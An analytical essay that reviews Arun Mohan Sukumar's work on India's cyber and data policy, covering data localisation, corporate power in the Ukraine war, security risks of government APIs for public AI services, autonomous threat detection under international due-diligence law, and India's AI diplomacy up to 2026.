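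Under this approach, India would accept Chinese technology but monitor it more closely, and would side with Western governments and companies on norms. The monitoring is the most useful part because it would also catch Pakistani and Iranian campaigns, for which the chapter gives better evidence. The Paris Call is non-binding and would not have restrained China.

The government was already taking a harder line. Basu, who co-wrote work with Sukumar on the cybercrime treaty, says in *Ideological Agnosticism and Selective Engagement* (2024) that India moved decisively to restrict Chinese suppliers in its 5G trials after the 2020 border clash. He sees this as a pragmatic judgement about economic and security interests rather than a commitment to the West.

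### Where should Indian data be stored?

Sukumar has published little on data localisation, a legal requirement to store or process certain data inside the country. His closest work on control of data is *Working with "Last Mile" Data Protection in India* (2017), a paper for the French research institute Ifri. He describes how makers of phones, operating systems and apps each set their own privacy rules, so users struggle to tell where their data goes or what they can do if someone misuses it. He attributes part of the confusion to unclear law.

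There are four main arguments for localisation, and Sukumar's writing supports some more than others. One is that police need evidence. *US pressure threatens to weaken data* (Sharma, 2019) reports that Indian agencies resented American reluctance to share data, including on the 2008 Mumbai attacks, and that government sources described the 2019 data protection bill as a response. Sukumar and Deo do not use this argument.

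Another argument is that Indians produce valuable data and should share in the profits. Sukumar accepts that the data is valuable. In *Digital corporate autonomy* (2025), Broeders, Sukumar and colleagues suggest that data was probably what technology companies gained most from helping Ukraine against Russia, but they do not conclude that countries should keep their data at home.

Localisation can also be a way to gain bargaining power. ORF's *Sovereignty in a 'Datafied' World* (2021) defines "data sovereignty" as a state's authority over the data its citizens generate within its borders. Basu reports that Indian officials often invoked the idea to defend the country's data rules at the World Trade Organization and the G20. Sukumar and Deo also wanted India to put pressure on foreign companies, but by using the size of its market, regardless of where the servers were.

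He accepts the security argument most clearly, but even there he cares more about supervision than about where data is stored. TikTok's owner had promised to store Indian data in India. Sukumar and Deo object that nobody was monitoring what Chinese companies collected, and note that a draft law would create an independent Data Protection Authority to do so. Their concern is justified, because a company can keep its servers in Mumbai and still let engineers in Beijing read the data.

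Indian law goes further towards localisation than anything he proposes in these texts. Tech Policy Press' *Data Localization* recounts that regulators required local storage of insurance records in 2015, payment data in 2018 and, in 2023, all data of securities firms that use cloud services. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, which covers personal data generally, leaves more to the government's judgement. Verfassungsblog's *Cross-Border Data Flows and India's Digital Sovereignty* (2025) criticised the draft rules of January 2025 for giving the executive "unfettered discretion" over localisation. The government kept this power in the final rules it issued that November.

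Observers disagree about whether the new law provides the supervision he wanted. Xavier's 2026 paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order*, compares the law's oversight to the European Union's. Verfassungsblog argues that India missed the chance to build robust institutions.

### When companies choose sides

A foreign company can withdraw a service from India even if the data the service depends on stays in the country. Broeders and colleagues examine companies with this kind of power in their 2025 article. They use "digital corporate autonomy" to mean technology companies' economic and political power to make their own choices in international conflicts, including the choice to do what a government wants. They argue against theories of international relations that treat companies as instruments of their home states.

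They argue that the companies have this autonomy because they own infrastructure or hold positions in supply chains that others cannot easily replace, and because governments increasingly rely on informal arrangements, which give companies more room to negotiate.

Their main case is Ukraine. When Russia invaded in 2022, Microsoft helped move the Ukrainian government's data to data centres elsewhere in Europe free of charge, a service worth 540 million dollars. Amazon carried data out of the country on portable storage devices. Palantir, an American data analysis company, supplied software that helps commanders choose targets. As far as is known, the US government had not asked Microsoft or Amazon for this help. But the companies were already doing what the government wanted, so their conduct is weak evidence of what they would have done if it had objected.

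Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, is a much better example. Ukraine's army depended on it for battlefield communications, but SpaceX restricted its use at least three times. In autumn 2022 it did not work beyond the front line as Ukrainian troops advanced. Musk also refused to enable it off Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, and in February 2023 the company limited its use for drone strikes. A senior American defence official recalled that the Pentagon "started to get a little panicked" because Musk could switch the service off. The Pentagon eventually agreed to share the cost.

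The other case is ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly agreed, informally and in secret, to restrict exports of chip-making technology to China. ASML said it would obey the Dutch rules that followed, but it kept selling less advanced machines to Chinese customers, who hurried to buy before the restrictions took effect. When the Americans complained, Dutch officials suggested they contact the company themselves. The Netherlands also promised 2.5 billion euros for the region around ASML's headquarters, partly to keep the company from moving major operations abroad.

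ASML could bargain and delay, but it could not refuse. The United States later restricted exports of any advanced chip-making equipment containing American components, which covered ASML's machines. (The Dutch foreign ministry helped fund the research, though the article hardly flatters the Dutch government.)

Musk and ASML both had something to lose by fully complying with their governments. ASML had Chinese customers, and Musk's car company, Tesla, depends on China, which opposed supplying Starlink to Ukraine. Both also controlled something that governments could not quickly get elsewhere. The article does not use these similarities to make a prediction. Because its definition of autonomy covers obedience as well as defiance, it is hard to think of any behaviour that would count against the theory.

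*Quasi-Sovereign Corporate Power* (Wang and Oberhauser, 2026) offers a narrower version, limited to companies that control technologies with no substitute. This fits India's experience better. About a third of TikTok's users were Indian when the government banned it, but the company could not prevent the ban, and Indians could watch short videos elsewhere. An army that relies on one satellite network, or a bank that keeps its records with one cloud company, is in a far weaker position.

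### What this means for India

Before Russia's invasion, Ukraine ran its government from servers in Kyiv that a few missiles could have destroyed. It changed its law in February 2022 so that official data could leave the country. Broeders and colleagues describe this as trading some digital sovereignty for resilience, because the data came under foreign law and the control of American companies.

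India would find it harder to move government data abroad. *Digital Sovereignty*, an article on officials' use of foreign messaging apps, notes that the Public Records Act of 1993 forbids taking government records, including digital ones, out of the country. Offenders face up to five years in prison, though few people have been charged. Strict localisation protects data from foreign courts but leaves it exposed to enemy missiles. Since India has territorial disputes with both China and Pakistan, there is a good case for allowing secure copies abroad before a war starts rather than waiting until one is under way.

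Indian alternatives would reduce the danger that a foreign supplier withdraws. According to Tech Policy Press' *India's Search for Digital Sovereignty*, ministers have promoted the Indian software company Zoho, and the education ministry has told its officers to use Zoho's applications. But office software is much easier to replace than a satellite network or a supply of advanced chips, where the article finds corporate power is greatest.

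In 2021 Sukumar and Deo treated Chinese companies mainly as possible instruments of Beijing. In the 2025 article, he and his co-authors objected to treating companies that way, but they studied American and Dutch cases and noted only that people often regard firms such as Huawei as tied to the Chinese government. They left open whether TikTok's owner could have refused an order from Beijing to interfere in an Indian election, and the security case for the ban depends heavily on the answer.

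American companies are not necessarily independent of Washington either. Broeders and colleagues observe that Donald Trump's return to office emboldened these companies to seek his help against foreign regulators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said he would work with Trump to push back against governments "going after American companies". A dispute between India and Meta could therefore become a dispute with the United States.

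### Does India have to choose?

Other studies support Sukumar's account of India's dependence but cast doubt on the idea that India is at a crossroads. Devanny and Laudrain (2025), in *Interpreting India's Cyber Statecraft*, find that India wants to depend less on China but still needs its imports, and probably some of its expertise and investment. They also think that India doesn't have to choose between a Western camp and a Chinese-Russian one, and doesn't want to. Basu points out that India has voted for contradictory Russian and American resolutions at the UN.

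Devanny and Laudrain advise Western governments to appeal to shared interests with India rather than shared values. They note that India has stayed out of both the American and the British-French efforts to regulate commercial spyware, possibly because it is reluctant to join Western initiatives it did not help shape. If so, Sukumar and Deo's hope that India would champion the Paris Call was optimistic.

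Their study also treats the Indian state as a danger, which the 2021 chapter largely ignores. From 2019, reports emerged that Pegasus, an Israeli spyware program, had been used against Indian journalists, activists and opposition politicians. The government neither confirmed nor denied using it and did not cooperate with a Supreme Court inquiry. Xavier also points to frequent internet shutdowns and rules that favour government access to data. Localisation would put more data within the government's reach, so it could make citizens less secure even as it protected them from foreign governments. Sukumar and Deo do not consider this risk, although Sukumar has criticised state control in his history of Indian technology and his work on the cybercrime treaty.

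Xavier still places India in the democratic camp by default, because of its institutions and its preference for working with other democracies. He worries more about the United States, which has retreated from international institutions and shows less interest in democratic norms. That weakens the case for looking west for partners in making rules, although practical cooperation has continued. *Strategic Upgrading* (Bian, 2025) describes growing American-Indian work on cyber security and technology. Xavier expects Trump to treat India more as a market than as a partner in setting norms. Access to that market is also India's strongest means of influencing the companies that hold its data.

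## What does he say about AI in public services, cyber defence and diplomacy?

Like foreign companies, the Indian state holds valuable data about Indians, including the Aadhaar identity database and a growing stock of health records. It wants developers to build AI services on such data. Sukumar (2023), in *The middleware dilemma of middle powers*, warns that attackers can also exploit whatever gives developers access.

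### Opening the databases

The chapter is about middle powers, states with regional weight and some influence over global rules but without the means of a great power. Many have too few doctors and teachers and hope that AI can do part of the work. Developers need data to train AI, and a government can supply it either by publishing whole datasets or by letting companies request data through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data or functions from another.

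Sukumar uses "middleware" for the digital public infrastructure (DPI) that sits between government databases and the services that use them. He expects many states to prefer it to publishing files, because it lets them decide what each company receives and for how long, and withdraw access later.

Programmers design APIs to make connecting easy, which often makes them less secure. The people running a government database can't see what happens inside the external applications that query it. After an attack, it is often unclear who has to fix the damage, and some APIs keep working long after their developers have abandoned them. Designers also tend to collect more data than they need, so a breach exposes more.

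Sukumar thinks AI makes this worse because hardly anyone supervises the exchange between an AI service and its users. Someone who tampered with the training data could make a diagnostic tool less accurate without taking it offline. Many start-ups also rent their machine learning tools from cloud companies and don't fully understand them. He cites Chengcheng Wan and colleagues, who studied 360 applications and found that developers routinely chose the wrong tool, for example confusing one that classifies an image with one that finds objects in it. Some read a probability as a plain yes or no. In a clinic, mistakes like these could hurt patients even without an attacker.

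A government must open its databases to get more than a few AI services, but opening them puts both the records and the services at risk. Sukumar thinks the choice is hardest for large emerging economies because they cannot afford to provide the same services in other ways.

He mentions one technique that would ease the dilemma, a "clean room", where developers train their models inside a closed environment that the records never leave. This would make leaks less likely, but it would not stop someone from feeding in false data. Sukumar doesn't ask how far clean rooms would resolve the dilemma, which is a pity, because the answer affects how much a government has to give up.

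### Three health systems

Singapore publishes data and largely leaves developers to work on their own. Its open data portal began in 2011 as a collection of files to download. Outsiders now use it mainly through APIs, and it has more than a hundred health datasets. The government had moved cautiously on digital health, possibly because hackers stole the details of 1.5 million patients from the SingHealth system in 2018. In October 2021 it issued guidelines on AI in healthcare, which advise developers to mask personal details, watch for maliciously introduced data and be ready to switch a device off and return to manual methods. Two weeks later it uploaded 40 more health datasets.

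The guidelines are not binding, and Sukumar criticises Singapore for relying on companies to regulate themselves. A small, rich state may be able to supervise them, but most countries that copied the model could not. Singapore doesn't fit his argument about exposure well, though, because much of the health data he lists is statistics, such as cancer rates and numbers of hospital facilities. The danger with these is that someone alters them, since a leak would reveal little about anyone.

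Brazil has had a universal health service since 1988 and specialised national databases since 1993, but the databases did not work together and the country had no single identity number to link them. The government had planned to test a data network in one province, but when the pandemic came it extended the network to the whole country. From July 2020 laboratories had to submit their COVID-19 results to the network. The health ministry then added APIs for vaccinations, pharmacy stocks and primary care.

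Sukumar expects Brazilian cities and local health providers to build their own APIs on top of this, so that universities and companies can try out AI services. Local governments may not test their code as carefully as a national agency would, so a flaw in one city's code could expose a national database.

In India the state designs the whole system. A 2018 strategy paper proposed a National Health Stack, in which each citizen would have a health ID and a lifelong record to share with doctors anywhere in the country. APIs would determine who could see which records and in how much detail, and specialised intermediaries would manage patients' consent. The states, which run health care under the constitution, were reluctant, much as they had been over NICNET in the 1980s. Large hospital groups also resisted. The pandemic helped the central government press ahead, because its contact-tracing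 app, Aarogya Setu, and its vaccination platform, CoWIN, gave it trained staff and ties with hospitals. The official blueprint included AI tools to support doctors' decisions in the fourth year but did not specify how to anonymise the records used to train them.

Sukumar worries about secrecy here. Officials who control every decision about the APIs may not be accountable to anyone outside government, and researchers may be unable to investigate a breach. He points out that the government used its executive power to force people to adopt Aadhaar and Aarogya Setu, and that its bureaucracy failed to respond to serious security incidents. This is harsher criticism of Aadhaar than reviewers found in *Midnight's Machines*.

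He discloses that he volunteers for iSPIRT, a Bengaluru non-profit that developed some of the Indian government's API-based infrastructure. He adds that he has no part in any work on digital health data and reports no conflict of interest. The chapter does not read like promotion, though it treats the spread of such infrastructure as more or less inevitable and spends little time on whether governments should build less of it.

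The chapter's evidence for the threat is thinner than its account of the three systems. Sukumar writes that India's identity system and Brazil's health app suffered serious breaches during the pandemic. But in the headlines he cites, hackers "targeted" the Aadhaar database and hit the Brazilian health ministry's website, and neither headline mentions an API. He gives no example of an attack on a public AI service, which is unsurprising because few such services existed in 2022. The chapter therefore identifies a plausible risk without showing how large it is.

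India has since moved closer to the situation he describes. Ashoka University's *Ashoka at AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that on 17 February 2026 the health minister launched SAHI, a national strategy for AI in healthcare, and a platform for testing health AI that the National Health Authority helped develop. At a panel that week, Anurag Agrawal, who heads the university's digital health centre, argued that health workers must still be able to work when digital tools fail. Singapore's guidelines already included much the same point about AI devices.

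### Allies and norms

Sukumar expects middle powers to respond to the dilemma in two ways. One is to defend themselves collectively. States that have usually avoided alliances may ask better-equipped countries to help them detect and respond to attacks. His example is the Quad, a group of four countries: the United States, Australia, India and Japan. Under the Quad Cybersecurity Partnership, they agreed to share information about threats, develop software standards and help build defences for critical infrastructure.

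The Quad, which includes neither Brazil nor Singapore, shows that India will accept this kind of help, but it doesn't show that middleware was the reason. As Sukumar himself says, the four members came together mainly because of China's military assertiveness, so they would probably have cooperated on cyber security anyway.

The other response is to promote norms on the security of AI services, perhaps modelled on Singapore's guidelines or on the work of the EU's cyber security agency. The GGE had already asked states to take reasonable steps against attacks launched from their own territory. Norms modelled on Singapore's guidelines would be much more specific, and would even cover how developers should protect an AI service's training data. He also wants governments to encourage industry standards for APIs, because these standards have lagged behind the use of APIs.

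### If a state can detect more, does it owe more?

A year earlier, in *‘Responsibility to detect?’*, Sukumar (2022) examined autonomous threat detection (ATD), defensive software that uses machine learning to find malicious activity across a network with little human supervision. Older tools tend to protect one part of a network each. But an organisation may now rent its storage from one company and its routing from another, so no administrator can see the whole network.

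Sukumar gives the example of ASTRID, a pilot software project supported by the European Union. One layer collects activity logs and traffic figures from every part of the network, and collects more wherever something looks odd. Algorithms in the next layer look for unusual behaviour. The last layer warns human administrators and suggests what to do. A government could require every operator in the country to install such a system, or it could connect its computer emergency team to the systems that companies already use, so that the team receives alerts automatically.

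Sukumar builds a legal argument from this. His first premise is that the duty of due diligence applies, or is coming to apply, in cyberspace. This duty requires a state to take reasonable steps to stop others from using its territory, with its knowledge, to harm another state. A state that takes those steps has fulfilled the duty even if the harm occurs. The International Court of Justice set out the principle in 1949 in the Corfu Channel case, between Britain and Albania.

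His next premise is that the standard rises as technology advances. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote that states must "keep abreast of technological changes" when they prevent cross-border harm from hazardous activities. A state may therefore be negligent if it still relies on precautions that were reasonable twenty years ago.

The last premise is that ATD lets states learn of attacks earlier. If all three premises hold, governments will have greater duties to other states than they do now. They will have to monitor networks and prevent attacks as well as stop those already under way.

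Much depends on what counts as knowledge. A state has *actual* knowledge when it receives credible information that a harmful operation is under way from its territory, and *constructive* knowledge when it did not know but should have. Sukumar thinks neither standard works well at present. Actual knowledge usually comes too late, because attackers take over machines long before they use them. By the time the state learns of the attack, stopping it may disrupt so many of the state's own services that it can call the effort unreasonable. Constructive knowledge is very hard for the victim to prove.

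Suppose attackers take over a rented server in state A and prepare to use it against hospitals in state B. Without ATD, the hosting company's logs record some odd traffic, but nobody in A's government sees the logs. A finds out only after the hospitals' systems fail and B traces the attack and complains. A now has actual knowledge and must act, but it may have to cut off many innocent customers. B can say that A should have noticed sooner, and A can reply that nobody could see the whole network.

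With ATD, the software detects days earlier that the server is behaving like machines involved in previous incidents, and it alerts A's emergency team. It may also show that the traffic is going to B. A can get the company to isolate the server, or at least warn B. If A does nothing, it can no longer honestly claim that it didn't know.

B would still have to prove that A received the alert, and A holds the record of it. Sukumar doesn't deal with this. An irresponsible government also has a reason not to install ATD, because a state that never looks will have less actual knowledge that it can be held responsible for. His second premise is meant to prevent that, because a state that fell behind on technology would be at fault for not looking. Without that premise, better detection would add only to the duties of conscientious states.

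### The objections

Sukumar acknowledges that, as of March 2022, states disagreed about whether a due diligence rule for cyberspace existed. Even legal scholars who accepted one tended to recognise only a duty to stop attacks, not to prevent or monitor for them. The Netherlands and Singapore both carry a lot of other countries' internet traffic, but the Dutch said the rule already existed, while Singapore asked what degree of knowledge it would require.

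He thinks states are moving towards a rule anyway. He points to the GGE's norm about territory and to the OEWG's decision in 2021 to drop draft wording that would have limited the norm to non-state groups acting for a government. Sukumar infers from this deletion that most states want a separate due diligence framework. The deletion is weak evidence for that, and he cites objections from only two countries, Germany and the Netherlands. His argument does show that if the duty exists, better detection makes it more demanding.

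A more technical objection is that detecting an anomaly does not amount to knowing about an attack. A network might have ten million events a day, of which a hundred are malicious. Software that caught 99% of those and wrongly flagged one harmless event in a thousand would produce about ten thousand false alarms a day. Only about one alert in a hundred would be real, so a government receiving them would know very little. These figures are invented, but Sukumar's third premise depends on real error rates, and he gives none for ASTRID or any other system. He says ATD would learn from earlier incidents to recognise attacks on other countries. It would have to do so very accurately before an alert could count as actual knowledge.

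ATD can also be intrusive, because it may use deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of traffic, to find out where an attack is heading. On the paper's last page, Sukumar warns that repressive governments may force companies to adopt ATD and use due diligence as a cover for surveillance. The problem deserved more space, because a legal duty to monitor would give every government, repressive or not, a good excuse for surveillance. Connecting emergency teams to companies' own systems seems much less dangerous than a compulsory state application, but he does not choose between them.

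He also expects cost and export controls to keep ATD out of reach of some developing countries. The law can allow for this, since the GGE, in its 2021 report, asked states only for steps that are "appropriate, reasonably available, and feasible". A poor country without ATD might therefore be doing all it should. But attackers would then have good reason to attack others through its networks, and the higher standard elsewhere would not make its neighbours safer.

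The other limits he lists are technical. Attackers could corrupt the software's training data, causing false alarms that would erode trust in it. ATD also collects information through APIs, so it shares some of the weaknesses he later described in the middleware chapter.

### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic thought the model too dangerous to release to the public, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). The company gave access to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could secure their systems. Britain's AI Security Institute also received access.

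India soon asked for access too. On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including India. According to NDTV (2026), the company did not name the Indian organisations. A week later, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic announced a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

Mythos finds flaws in software, so it does not prove that ATD, which looks for intruders in a network, works. But Mythos does make speed more important. Takshashila Institution's *Three Things India Should Do in the Age of Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery* quotes a warning from CERT-In, India's computer emergency team, that attackers could exploit a newly disclosed critical flaw "within hours, not weeks". A state that waits for a diplomatic complaint will act far too late, which supports Sukumar's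 case for automatic detection. But faster attacks also leave less time between the first anomaly and the damage, and so less time for the early warning ATD is supposed to provide. Takshashila adds that CERT-In and India's other cyber agencies had limited powers and capacity even before Mythos. More alerts would not help them much unless they also had the staff and authority to act.

Sukumar was right that access to defensive tools would be uneven. He had expected cost or export controls to cause this, but in the case Pradhan (2026) describes in *The Making of a Mythos*, it began with a company's decision about whom to trust. In the middleware chapter, Sukumar also expected middle powers to seek help from stronger states. With Mythos they had to ask a company, which is closer to the situation he and his co-authors examined in their 2025 article on corporate power.

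Chatham House says middle powers can either align with the United States or China in the hope of getting access, or coordinate with one another. It prefers coordination, through shared information about threats, joint response teams and emergency channels to governments and companies. The Quad, Sukumar's model, combines elements of both, since three middle powers cooperate in it with the United States, whose companies control the tools.

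Some Indian analysts want India to depend less on those tools. In *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype*, Prakash (2026) calls reliance on proprietary models for national security an unacceptable supply-chain risk and argues for more open-source resources. Pradhan wants India to update or replace the old systems that run its critical infrastructure. This work is tedious and expensive, but India can do it without anyone's permission, and it would make public databases safer whichever AI model attackers used.

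### The AI summits

Sukumar appears to have published nothing on military AI or on the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. Ashoka University's list of his publications includes only two works on AI, the 2022 paper and the 2023 chapter, and the university's account of its part in the summit does not mention him. In April 2024 he took part in an online conversation on India's DPI, but the announcement gives only the subject (Institute for Competitiveness, *Digital Public Infrastructure in India*, 2024).

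His forecast that middle powers would turn to diplomacy on AI can be compared with what India did. Nachiappan (2026) writes in *India’s AI Diplomacy through the AI Impact Summit* that the Indian government tried to shift the global discussion towards access to AI and the needs of developing countries, while strengthening its own supply-chain partnerships. Research ICT Africa reports in *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) that 88 countries signed the final declaration, but asks what it will mean for governance led by the Global South. The declaration refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks, and Brookings suggests in *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* that American support for the declaration may show some openness to cooperation on those terms.

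Digital Watch's *Scaling AI for Billions* (2026) summarises a panel on DPI at which speakers discussed threats to the security of AI services, such as data leaks and the manipulation of models. India's main theme, however, was access. India was active in diplomacy, as Sukumar had predicted, but its priority was different from the one he had in mind.

Middle powers have also led the diplomacy on military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM, the intergovernmental summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, held in 2023, 2024 and 2026. Support has fallen. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) reports that 85 states attended the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, but only 40 had endorsed its outcome document by late February. More than 60 had endorsed the previous one. Neither the United States nor China signed, and delegates told Waldersee (*US, China opt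 out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026) that tensions between Washington and Europe had made some countries hesitate. Spain's foreign ministry later listed 45 states in its *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), including Singapore and Pakistan but not India or Brazil.

India's *UNSG Submission* to the United Nations supports regulating how armed forces use AI, but not the technology itself, and calls human judgement and oversight essential. India (2025) voted for a UN resolution on the subject in November but abstained on two paragraphs because it does not accept that human rights law creates obligations in armed conflict. NDTV reported that at talks in Geneva in June 2026, India's ambassador said responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines" and asked for fair access to AI for developing countries.
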